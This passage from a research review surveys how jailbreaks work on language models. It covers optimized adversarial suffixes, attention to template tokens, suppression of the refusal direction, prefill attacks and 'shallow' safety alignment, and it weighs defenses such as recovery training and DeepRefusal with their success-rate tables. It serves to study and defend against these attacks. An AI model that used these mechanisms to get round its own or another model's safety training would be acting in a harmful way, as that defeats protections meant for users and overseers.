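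They also tested the role of dominance by weakening it. They scaled down the strongest 1% of the attention connections from the user's text to the template tokens, without marking which words belonged to the suffix. They used a mixture of test prompts in which 60% of the attacks originally succeeded. The success rate fell to 9.3% on Gemma2-2B, 16.3% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 23.7% on Llama-3.1-8B, while scores on two general tests fell by at most 2.2 points. This is the best evidence that the mechanism matters beyond Gemma. It is weaker evidence that the method would work as a defense, because nobody had optimized the suffixes against it.

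Other studies differ on how much attention explains. *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that models pay less attention to the unsafe part of a request under many kinds of jailbreak, and that two defenses work to the extent that they restore this attention. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) studied harmful requests inside misleading wrapper text and found that the wrappers drew the model's attention equally whether it refused or complied.

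The second result concerns wrappers, not optimized suffixes, but it is consistent with Gemma refusing some prompts despite high dominance. Drawing attention away from the request is probably not enough. What the suffix adds to the template tokens should also matter, since text that pointed toward refusal could dominate them just as well. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the size of the suffix's contribution and left its direction to future work.

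### Whether the model still registers the harm

If the template tokens receive little information from the request, the model might no longer represent the request as harmful. The evidence is mixed. Arditi and colleagues note that their result contrasts with an earlier one. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) found that adversarial suffixes did not significantly change a model's representation of harmfulness. The two results are compatible if the model represents harmfulness and refusal along separate directions.

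Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that attacks bypass the model's safety signals without erasing them. They tried several kinds of attack, including GCG, on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and kept the cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered it under attack. This left 378 cases for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3, out of about 10,000 attempts. They then estimated how much each attention head contributed to the refusal direction. About 20 heads in each model, mostly in early layers, contributed less under attack than on the plain request, and a similar number, mostly in the middle layers, contributed more.

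To test the first group of heads, the researchers imitated its suppression on plain harmful requests. Llama-3 then complied with 99.5% of them and Llama-2 with 83.7%, compared with 4.0% and 10.2% when the researchers suppressed random heads instead. Suppressing a few heads is therefore usually enough to stop refusal, although this doesn't prove that real attacks work only this way.

The evidence that the other signals survive is weaker. Under attack, the average size of the activity in the middle layers fell to 56% of its level for plain harmful requests in Llama-2 and 72% in Llama-3. Part of the remaining activity was also a response to the attack itself. The harmful words had about the same effect on both groups of heads, but the text added by the attack lowered the first group by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the second by about as much. The increase in the second group may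 therefore be a response to strange text rather than to the harm in the request. The study also pools optimized suffixes with other attacks, so its averages may not hold for suffixes alone.

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write pairs of stories that differ in one concept, such as honesty or deception, and used the difference between the average activations as a direction for that concept. They then measured how adding an optimized suffix changed the activations at the last template token along 1,036 such directions in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The largest changes included shifts toward generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest was toward answering requests written in code, which a suffix made of odd tokens resembles.

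A shift toward harmful content makes more sense if the model still represents the subject and is now preparing to answer than if the suffix had simply made the request look harmless. But the researchers warn that a large value along one direction may come from a related direction, and they chose the biggest shifts from more than a thousand.

They also pushed the activations back during the attacks. On Qwen3-8B, this lowered the average StrongREJECT score of the answers from 0.527 to 0.079, and the model refused at most 0.6% of harmless requests. Pushes of the same size in random directions lowered the score to 0.377, so part of the effect came simply from disturbing the network. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell from 0.340 to 0.201, while random pushes hardly changed it. The directions matter on both models, but on Llama they account for less than half of the suffix's effect.

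### The refusal direction as a target

Since successful suffixes lower the component along the refusal direction, a search could try to lower that component directly, regardless of how the answer is worded. Cakar and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B. They expected this target to act on the cause of refusal rather than a symptom, as the affirmative prefix does. They also expected it to transfer better to new requests, because the refusal direction is an average over many requests.

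They compared five versions of the target. Two of them, both of which the search minimizes, are

$$L_{\text{one}}(a) = \left(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_{p}^{(l)}\right)^2, \qquad L_{\text{all}}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l,\,i}\left(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_{i}^{(l)}\right)^2$$

The first target uses a single layer $l$ and position $p$, chosen because removing the direction found there was especially effective at stopping refusal. The second averages over all $N$ combinations of layer and position. Of the next two, one averages over all positions in one layer, and the other over all layers at one position. The fifth is the first without the square, so it favors a negative component, while the others aim for zero.

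For each target, the researchers optimized one suffix on a set of harmful requests and tested it on new ones. They scored the answers by checking for the absence of refusal phrases and by using two judge models. The table gives the percentage of answers that each method counted as harmful.

| Condition | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Suffix, affirmative prefix | 76 | 0 | 0 |
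| Suffix, one layer and position | 84 | 6 | 4 |
| Suffix, one layer and position, negative | 81 | 3 | 3 |
| Suffix, one layer, all positions | 81 | 3 | 1 |
| Suffix, all layers, one position | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Suffix, all layers and positions | 91 | 9 | 1 |
| Direction removed from the model | 98 | 54 | 62 |

The internal targets look nearly as effective as removing the direction when effectiveness is measured by counting refusal phrases. But according to HarmBench's judge, none of them produced harmful answers to more than 4% of the requests, compared with 62% for removing the direction.

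This also weakens one of the paper's conclusions about refusal. Cakar and colleagues report that the target covering all layers and positions did best, and suggest that refusal is spread across the network or that a wider target guides the search better. That target was ahead when measured by refusal phrases and by Llama Guard, but it scored below the single-position target with HarmBench's judge. The judges' scores are so low that the order may well be chance.

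The study used one model and a 200-step search, and kept the suffix with the lowest loss on each target. A second run might have produced a different ranking.

### Why so few of the answers were harmful

Part of the gap comes from how refusals are counted. With no suffix, 39% of the answers contained none of the listed refusal phrases, yet neither judge found any of them harmful. Llama-2 must often decline in words that the list doesn't cover, so the rise to 76% or 91% in the first column may partly reflect refusals in different words. The counting method doesn't explain why the last column is so low.

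The short search probably explains more. Searches targeting the affirmative prefix scored zero with both judges under the same conditions, although longer searches with that target have jailbroken Llama-2-7B many times. The internal targets may have failed for the same reason. Cakar and colleagues don't report how low the refusal component was for their final suffixes, so much of it may have remained when the searches ended.

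A third difference is that removal deletes the component at every position, including each new token the model writes, whereas the targets covered only the prompt. With the targets, the model could rebuild the refusal signal once it started to answer. The copying experiment is evidence against this being the main explanation, since changing only the template tokens was usually enough for a jailbreak. But that experiment used Gemma2-2B, and the changes came from suffixes that had already worked.

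The explanation most informative about the target itself is that suffixes have side effects. Removing the refusal direction leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, so the model still represents the request, while a suffix can change any part of the vector. Harmless requests also have a low refusal component, so the search can meet its target by making the request unrecognizable or by replacing it with a harmless one. The affirmative prefix restates the request, but the internal targets contain nothing that keeps the model on the subject. A search that exploited this would produce answers with no refusal phrases and no harmful content, which is the pattern in the table. This can't be the full explanation, because the affirmative prefix produces nearly the same pattern.

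A small experiment by Ball and colleagues fits this explanation. On Llama-3.2-1B, they kept the affirmative-prefix target and added a reward for pushing away from refusal. The share of request-suffix pairs that succeeded rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at best, and fell to about 1% when the reward had more weight. The push had predicted success well in their main data, but all of those suffixes came from searches for agreement. A search that selects for the push can find suffixes that push away from refusal without getting an answer to the request. A low refusal component is therefore probably an inconsistent target, even though it predicts success well among suffixes found by other means.

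To separate these explanations, a researcher could keep Cakar and colleagues' suffixes in the prompt and also remove the refusal direction from the model. If the share of harmful answers rose to around 62%, that would mean the suffixes had left too much of the refusal signal in place. If it stayed near zero, that would mean they had damaged the request, and a longer search with the same target would be unlikely to help.

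## Why safety training may reach only the first few tokens

An attack that targets an affirmative prefix optimizes for only a handful of words, and on some models that is enough to get a harmful answer. The best-known explanation is that safety training mainly affects the opening of the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) found that the chat versions of Llama-2 and Gemma differ from their base models mostly in the first few tokens. When the researchers supplied the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2 gave a harmful answer about half of the time. Others have since tried to explain why training would stop so early. The pattern is well supported, but it only describes where in the answer training has its effect. A model can show this pattern and still recognize that what it is writing is harmful.

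### The definition and its extreme case

Qi and colleagues call safety training shallow if it changes the base model's output probabilities mainly over the very first few tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. Let $h = (h_1, \dots, h_T)$ be a harmful answer to a request $x$. Its probability splits into two factors:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_2, \dots, h_T \mid x, h_1)$$

In the extreme case, training lowers the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The model then never gives the harmful answer by itself, but anyone who supplies the first token always gets the rest. Deep safety training would also keep the probability of the remaining answer low after the first $k$ harmful tokens, for every $k$ up to some large number.

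An ordinary safety test measures only how often a model gives a harmful answer, so it can't show whether the model rarely starts one or usually stops after starting. Suppose one model writes the first token of a harmful answer with probability 0.001 and then completes the answer with probability 0.9, while for another model both probabilities are 0.03. Both models give the harmful answer 9 times in 10,000. If someone writes the first token for them, the first model completes the answer 90% of the time and the second 3% of the time.

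### Depth in the answer, in the network and in understanding

"Shallow" here refers to depth in the answer, counted in tokens, rather than depth in the network. A transformer passes every token through all its layers, so training that changes only the first word of a refusal may still have changed computations throughout the network.

How well a model understands harm is a separate question from how far into an answer its safety training reaches. A model may represent what is wrong with a request throughout its answer but have learned to act on it only at the start. Kwon's prefilled Qwen2.5-1.5B seems to be an example, since it complied even though the harm signal at the end of the prompt was intact. Conversely, a model could learn to stop whenever certain words appear, however late, without understanding why they are dangerous.

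### Where the trained and base models differ

To locate the effect of safety training, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model one token at a time. They took the 330 requests in HEx-PHI and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. At every position $k$, they gave both models the request and the harmful answer so far, and compared their probabilities for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

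$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, h_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the chat model assigns more probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model. For example, suppose there are only two possible next tokens, "I" and "Sure". If the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.96 and the base model gives it 0.20, the divergence is 1.39. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.50, the divergence is 0.005.

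In both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than in later ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 within 20 tokens.

Differences between chat and base models also fade over the course of harmless text, so the fading alone is weaker evidence of a safety problem than it looks. Bach and colleagues counted the tokens that the base model favored more than the chat model did. Over the answer, the count fell from about 45 to 35 in harmful contexts and from about 30 to 25 in ordinary ones. The two models were not an exact pair, since the base model was Llama-3.1 and the chat model was Llama-3. Qi and colleagues also cite earlier work that found such fading outside safety. As a text gets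 longer, it increasingly constrains what any model will write next.

A chat model can also tend to start refusing partway through an answer even when its divergence from the base model is low. Suppose the base model has a 0.1% chance of starting a refusal at any given position, and the chat model a 5% chance. The divergence at each position is only about 0.15, but over 20 positions the chat model would start refusing in 64% of its answers. The measure also doesn't show the direction of a difference, as Qi and colleagues point out. To learn whether a model recovers from a harmful start, researchers have to begin its answer with harmful text and read how the model continues.

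### What a forced refusal does to a base model

Qi and colleagues first tried the opposite, forcing base models to begin with a refusal. Chat models start their refusals in very few ways. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the HEx-PHI requests, and Gemma 1.1 7B began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. The table gives the percentage of the base models' answers that were harmful when the researchers supplied such an opening.

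| Forced opening | Llama-2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |

The chat versions gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests without any forced opening. A five-word opening is therefore enough to bring a base model close to a chat model's safety on this test. Pretraining data contains many refusals, and base models learn from it to predict that a text opening with a refusal will rarely go on to provide the thing refused.

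This shows that training could reach nearly the same score by making a refusal opening likely and changing nothing else. It doesn't show that this happened when Llama-2 and Gemma were trained, which is why the comparison of probabilities matters.

A fine-tuning experiment also suggests that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values and constrained later tokens only weakly, the rate rose to just 4.6%. With the weak constraint on all tokens, it reached 86.2%. So in ordinary use, preserving the probabilities of the first few tokens preserves most of the model's refusal behavior. But the models in this test wrote their own openings, so the experiment didn't test how they would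 continue from a harmful opening supplied to them.

### When the answer already contains harmful text

To test this directly, the researchers prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers with the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and let the model continue.

| Harmful tokens prefilled | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (%) | 0 | 42.1 | 51.5 | 56.1 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 47.9 |

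Most of the change comes with the first five tokens, as the idea of shallow training predicts. But after 40 harmful tokens, 43% of the answers still did not count as harmful, so Llama-2 is some way from the extreme case. The scoring may explain part of that 43%, because GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 and the researchers counted only fives as harmful. An answer with some harmful content could therefore count as safe.

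*Any-Depth Alignment* extends the test to newer models and longer harmful texts. After 25 harmful tokens, refusal rates on AdvBench fell from about 100% to below 10%, including for GPT-OSS. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens. Gemma-2-9B refused between 0% and 1.3% of requests after 500 tokens, depending on the request set. These rates are based on refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so they would not include cases where a model changed to a harmless subject without using such a phrase.

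As a third symptom, Qi and colleagues report that Llama-2 sometimes gives a harmful answer if it is sampled enough times. An attack that tries about 50 sampling settings per request and keeps the most harmful answer succeeded on 54.9% of HEx-PHI requests. They explain that random sampling occasionally produces an opening that isn't a refusal, and the model then continues with the answer. This is plausible, but if the samples were independent, a 1.6% chance of a harmful answer per sample would be enough to produce this result, and such a small chance needs no special explanation.

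### What the training data leave out

One proposed cause is that safety training almost never includes examples of a model starting a harmful answer and then refusing. People don't naturally write such examples, so refusals in supervised fine-tuning data appear only at the start of a response.

Reinforcement learning could in principle fill this gap, because the model learns from its own answers, including the bad ones. But each situation counts only as often as the model gets into it. The weight on learning what to do after the harmful tokens $h_1, \dots, h_k$ is proportional to

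$$P(h_1, \dots, h_k \mid x)$$

As a model gets better at refusing immediately, it can learn less about refusing later in an answer. If it starts a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, 100,000 sampled answers contain about ten chances to learn to recover from one. Learning to recover would also barely raise the average reward, since the model already avoids the penalty in the other 99,990 answers.

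Preference training is a partial exception, because the rejected answer in a pair may be a complete harmful response. The loss then includes the later harmful tokens. But the loss depends on the probability of the whole response, which the model can lower by making only the first token less likely.

If missing examples are the cause, training on more refusals of the usual kind shouldn't help. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on ordinary refusals of harmful requests. The model still gave harmful answers 75.3% of the time after 25 harmful tokens and 84.3% after 100.

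Different training produces a different pattern. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess the conversation before replying, and the largest divergence from the base model moved from the refusal opening to the point where the model commits to a decision. In *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, the divergence stayed high along the answer on safety prompts and low on general ones. The measure has the same limits here as before. Still, both results suggest that the concentration on the first tokens comes from how developers usually train models, and that it isn't an unavoidable property of language models. (Others have trained models directly on recovering from a harmful start.)

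### Why late tokens may teach the model little

The other proposed cause is that late tokens change the model less than early ones, even when the training data includes them. Bach and colleagues give two reasons. Early tokens have shorter chains of dependency behind them, so the training signal reaches them more strongly. They also influence every later prediction, so they receive signal from many terms of the loss.

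The first reason is doubtful for a transformer. The training data supply all the earlier tokens, and the path from the loss back through the layers is the same length at the 3rd position as at the 300th. Bach and colleagues define the size of the gradient at each position, but their main evidence is output probabilities and attack results, which don't directly test this account of the gradients.

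Lyu and colleagues give a more convincing reason, which is that the base model can already predict the late tokens. If the model gives the correct token a probability $p$, the derivative of the loss $-\log p$ with respect to that token's raw score is $-(1-p)$. Its size is 0.95 when the probability is 0.05, but only 0.01 when the probability is 0.99. The base model gives the first word of a refusal a low probability, so training on that word changes the model a lot. Once "I cannot fulfill" is in place, the base model already gives something like the rest a high probability, so training on the rest changes it little.

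Their central proposition makes this precise under two assumptions. The first, which they call autoregressive consistency, is that the base model becomes almost certain of the next token once an answer is under way. For every request $x$ and answer $y$ in the training data, and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a position $t_c$ such that

$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t) > 1 - \epsilon \qquad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

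The second is that the derivatives of the model's raw scores with respect to its parameters $\theta$ have a norm of at most $C$. It then follows that, at the start of safety training,

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t) \rVert < C\sqrt{2\epsilon} \qquad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

To prove the bound, let $\mathbf{p}$ be the vector of next-token probabilities. Its derivatives with respect to the raw scores form the matrix $A = \text{diag}(\mathbf{p}) - \mathbf{p}\mathbf{p}^{\top}$, whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1. The squared norm of $A$ is therefore at most its trace, which is $1 - \lVert \mathbf{p} \rVert^2$. Since one token has probability above $1 - \epsilon$, the trace is less than $1 - (1-\epsilon)^2 < 2\epsilon$. Multiplying by the derivatives of the scores gives the bound.

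The proposition covers both refusals and harmful answers. For refusals, it means that late tokens contribute little to training. Harmful answers are the case that matters for prefilling, and there it means that the model's predictions are hard to shift once the answer is under way, because small changes to the parameters barely affect them.

A theorem extends the result from the start of training to a fixed number of training steps. It further assumes bounds on the second derivatives of the late-token probabilities and on the gradient of the loss, and steps small enough to limit the total change in the parameters. The late-token predictions then stay close to those of the base model. The theorem also assumes, without proving it, that the same small steps are enough to teach the model to refuse at the beginning of a response.

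The proof's weak point is its assumption of near certainty. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability rose sharply after the first positions, but only to around 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound becomes $C$, which holds for any probabilities. The researchers argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings would do, and say their data support a "soft" version of the assumption. The soft version is a reasonable intuition, but the proof doesn't cover it.

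Qi and colleagues found some direct evidence for this intuition. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, the loss and its gradient were much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. The gradients were also largest at the first few tokens when they fine-tuned the model on harmless tasks such as summarizing. Both measurements come from fine-tuning done after safety training, so they show that the training signal can concentrate on early tokens, but not that it did so while Llama-2 was learning to refuse.

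Lyu and colleagues also infer that if models mainly continue whatever text is under way, harmful text should redirect them wherever it appears, which the idea of depth alone would not predict. When they placed short harmful passages after the beginning of an ordinary refusal, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B continued harmfully more than 75% of the time. For these models, how recent the harmful text is may matter more than how far it is from the beginning.

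### Why prefilled agreement often fails on newer models

These results seem to conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues, who prefilled the response with "Sure, here is" and the request but still got few harmful answers. If safety training affects only the opening, forcing the opening should have been enough to produce harmful answers. The experiments differ in the forced text, the models and the scoring, and each difference explains part of the conflict.

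The forced text probably matters most. Zhu and colleagues forced a phrase that announces an answer, so the model still had to produce the first harmful content itself. Qi and colleagues forced the beginning of an actual harmful answer. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) found that, across six recent open models, a general phrase of agreement worked on 19.6% of requests on average, while one that named the request worked on 47.1%. Bach and colleagues report a similar difference in Llama-3.1-8B, where prefilling succeeded 47.5% of the time with four tokens and 90.1% with a full target sequence.

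The studies also tested different models. Qi and colleagues used Llama-2 and the first Gemma generation, while three of Zhu and colleagues' four models were newer. The newer ones may have learned to correct themselves after a familiar opening, as Zhu and colleagues suggest. But newer models are not generally harder to jailbreak by prefilling. In Bach and colleagues' tests, the success rate was 23.0% on Llama-2-7B, 85.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B and 96.1% on Qwen-3-8B. If Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 did learn to recover, they seem to do so only after particular openings.

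Scoring explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies. In Zhu and colleagues' test, prefilling eliminated direct refusals, and the attacks that still failed produced incomplete or unfaithful answers, which the strict judge did not count as successes. Counting refusal phrases, as *Any-Depth Alignment* does, would have made the same answers look like a collapse of safety. The two studies' results for Gemma-2-9B are consistent. The model rarely refuses after a phrase of agreement but often writes something harmless, and it almost never refuses after 500 tokens of harmful text.

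A cleaner comparison would use the same models and judge throughout, and vary only how much harmful content the forced text contains. If safety training affected only the first few tokens, forcing five tokens of simple agreement should work about as well as forcing five tokens of harmful content. Existing results suggest that agreement works less well, and that safety training still has some effect until the harmful content begins.

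### Safety training as a surface filter

Some writers go further and treat safety training as a thin layer over an unchanged model. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that such training "merely increases the probability of existing refusal behavior patterns" and leaves the ability to produce harmful content in place. Much of this is right, since base models can already continue a refusal and chat models can still write harmful answers when the opening is prefilled. But the argument relies on an analogy with research on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Safety training may also greatly change how a model decides whether to use a harmful ability, even if the ability remains.

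Several results are hard to explain if refusal is only a habit of starting with certain words. For instance, Kwon restored refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B's prefilled answers by adding the harm direction. This worked in 42% of cases when applied over the first half of the response, which covered the prefilled text and about seven generated tokens, but in only 6% when applied over the second half, even at double strength. Refusal in this model is shallow in that it depends on a short period near the start, but during that period the model responds to a signal about harm.

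*Any-Depth Alignment* found that models' activations still carry a signal of harm deep into an answer. The researchers interrupted harmful answers by inserting the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. A linear classifier reading the residual stream at those tokens distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy, at depths of up to 500 tokens. The classifier did much worse at the last ordinary token of the answer. The comparison did not include base models, so we can't tell whether safety training or pretraining produced the signal.

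Inserting the tokens also made most of the models with stronger safety training refuse again more than 95% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so even after 500 harmful tokens. This result can be read as evidence for or against the claim that safety training reaches only the first few tokens. The models evidently still have what they need to refuse hundreds of tokens into a harmful answer. But the inserted tokens mark the start of a new turn, which is where training taught the models to refuse. On this reading, they still recognize harm far into an answer but usually act on it only at the start of a turn.

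Bach and colleagues provide evidence that safety training still has some effect on the probabilities of later tokens. At each step, they lowered the scores of tokens that were more likely under the base model than under the chat model. This amplified whatever difference remained between the two models, and the success rate of four-token prefilling on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The remaining difference seems to make answers safer, although it is normally too small to decide the outcome. The intervention was strong, with a divergence of 6 to 10 from the base model, so some of the safe answers may just have been poor ones. Scores on general tests mostly changed by a point or two.

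Shallow training is also an incomplete explanation of jailbreaks. Qi and colleagues say it does not account for every vulnerability, and an attack that disguises a request can succeed without manipulating the opening of the response. But they claim that attacks aimed at an affirmative prefix work by exploiting shallow training. Ben-Tov and colleagues' results on Gemma2-2B complicate that claim, because most optimized suffixes still helped when the response already began with agreement. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, concludes that accounts in which safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing its internal representations are still hypotheses about particular models and interventions.

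## Training refusal to reach further, and testing it with a different target

If safety training is shallow because the data contain no harmful answers that turn into refusals, developers can add such examples. Qi and colleagues did this with Llama-2-7B-Chat. When they prefilled five harmful tokens, the extra training cut the share of harmful answers from 42.1% to 2.8%. Optimized suffixes remained more effective, though their success rate on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. Later methods have lowered both rates further, some by intervening on the model's internal states. But researchers have tested nearly all of these methods with attacks designed for ordinary models. Circuit breaking looked almost immune to suffixes until Geisler and colleagues changed the target that the suffixes were optimized to produce.

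### Recovery examples

A recovery example joins a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$. The text switches abruptly, so the first step of some instructions may break off into "I cannot fulfill your request". The model trains on

$$\min_\theta \;\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

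The first term makes the refusal likely even after a harmful start. The second preserves the model's behavior on ordinary instructions $x'$, because the answers $y'$ come from the model before the extra training. Qi and colleagues set $k$ to 0 half of the time, which gives a normal refusal, and otherwise drew it uniformly from 1 to 100. They used only 256 harmful requests. Llama-2's own safety data are not public, so they added the examples in a further round of fine-tuning, which they consider worse than including them from the start.

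They also varied the maximum length of the harmful starts that the model saw in training. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after different amounts of prefilled text.

| Longest start in training | 5 tokens prefilled | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no recovery examples | 42.1 | 56.1 | 57.0 | 47.9 |
| 5 tokens | 3.0 | 30.6 | 41.8 | 40.0 |
| 25 tokens | 0.9 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 22.7 |
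| 100 tokens | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 6.7 |

Training on starts of up to five tokens worked against five-token starts but was much less effective against 40-token ones. With training on starts of up to 25 tokens, the rate after 160 tokens was still less than half that of the original model, so part of the effect persisted well beyond the lengths used in training.

*Any-Depth Alignment* tested a recovery-trained version of Gemma-2-9B after 500 harmful tokens. It refused 47–61% of requests, depending on the request set, while the ordinary version almost never refused. The paper concludes that recovery training merely moves the point of failure deeper into the answer, which is a fair warning to developers. But if this version was also trained on starts of up to 100 tokens, it refused about half of the requests at five times that depth, which a habit tied to particular positions would not produce.

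Recovery training made Llama-2 only slightly less useful. Its win rate against a reference model on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its scores on five other tests changed by at most 1.3 points. The evidence on wrongful refusals is mixed. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that recovery training lowered Gemma-2's refusal rate on the harmless prompts in XSTest from 14.0% to 12.8%, but increased wrongful refusals by Llama-2.

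The new behavior is also easy to lose. After 50 steps of ordinary instruction training, the recovery-trained Gemma-2's refusal rate at 100 harmful tokens dropped from 90% to 10%.

### Why suffixes kept more of their force

After recovery training, the success rate of prefilling five tokens fell to about 7% of its original value. The success rate of suffix attacks fell to 29% of its original value on AdvBench and to 50% on HEx-PHI, where it went from 36.5% to 18.4%.

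Part of this gap comes from how the researchers ran the tests. They took the prefilled text from another model's answers, so it did not adapt to the retrained Llama-2. The suffix search ran again on the retrained model and could find whatever still worked there. They also ran ten searches for each model and averaged the three most successful ones. Bach and colleagues, who tested recovery training on Llama-2 with their own searches, found that suffix success fell from 51.0% to 1.6%. Their first figure has a standard deviation of 42.9 points, so the outcome depends heavily on which searches one counts. (The system message can't explain the gap. Qi and colleagues included Llama-2's safety message in the suffix tests and left it out of the prefilling tests, which should have made suffixes look weaker.)

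Another part may come from the training. Every recovery example contains an unaltered request, so the template tokens still carry their usual refusal signal while the model learns to recover. A suffix weakens that signal and stays in the prompt while the model writes, so the model may not recover as it did in training.

An experiment by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, supports this second explanation. Their method, DeepRefusal, combines recovery examples with random removal of the refusal direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ during training. At layer $l$ and token position $t$, the residual stream vector becomes

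$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\, \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x})$$

where $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are random switches, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. At the setting they preferred, $p = 0.5$, this removes the direction at about a quarter of all combinations of layer and position. (They do the same to the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks.) The model still has to produce the refusal, so it must learn to do so when the direction is partly missing.

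The researchers trained Llama-3-8B with and without each of the two ingredients. The table gives attack success rates in percent. For the middle column, they recomputed the refusal direction on each trained model and removed it.

| Training | Prefilling | Direction removed | GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 82.7 | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| With harmful starts | 3.0 | 77.7 | 50.0 |
| With random removal | 83.7 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
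| With both | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Each part of the training protects against the attack it resembles and gives almost no protection against the other. Refusing after a harmful start and refusing without the refusal direction are therefore separate skills, at least in this model.

In the last column, half of the attacks still succeeded against one kind of protection, but almost none succeeded against both. The simplest explanation is that a suffix can work either by forcing the opening or by weakening the refusal direction, and the search finds whichever route is still open. If a suffix had to do both, either protection alone would have stopped it. Recovery examples block only one of these routes.

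This result comes from one model and at most 100 requests, though the gap between 50% and 2% is much larger than the variation between repeated searches. Results differed on two other models. Training with harmful starts alone cut the suffix success rate from 82% to 40% on Mistral-7B, but from 46% to 2% on Gemma-7B, so Gemma hardly needed the second ingredient. Before any of this training, Llama-3 had a suffix success rate of only 24%, and fine-tuning it further on ordinary refusals made it more vulnerable.

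### Refusing without the old direction

DeepRefusal has a clearer drawback than recovery examples alone. As $p$ rises from 0 to 0.5, the success rate of suffix attacks on Llama-3 falls from 50% to 2%, but the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses grows from 20.0% to 28.5%. At $p = 1$, the model refuses half of them. These prompts come from XSTest and a similar set, and are meant to provoke mistaken refusals. Xie and colleagues don't report how often the original model refused them, so the full increase is unknown. Llama-3's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, dropped from 6.89 to 5.94.

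Recomputing the direction on the trained model adapts the test to the defense. On Llama-2-7B, removing the original model's direction no longer produced any harmful answers, but removing the recomputed one produced them 36.9% of the time. Training seems to have moved much of this model's refusal to a new direction, which the same method can still find and remove. On Llama-3 and Gemma, removing the recomputed direction produced harmful answers at most 0.2% of the time, except in one Llama-3 run, where the rate was 3.3%. Refusal in those two models may no longer depend on any single direction, or the difference between averages may have become a poor way to find that direction.

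The method did not transfer to every kind of attack. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, still succeeded 73.5% of the time on the trained Mistral-7B, compared with at most 0.2% on the other three models.

### Penalizing the base model's preferences

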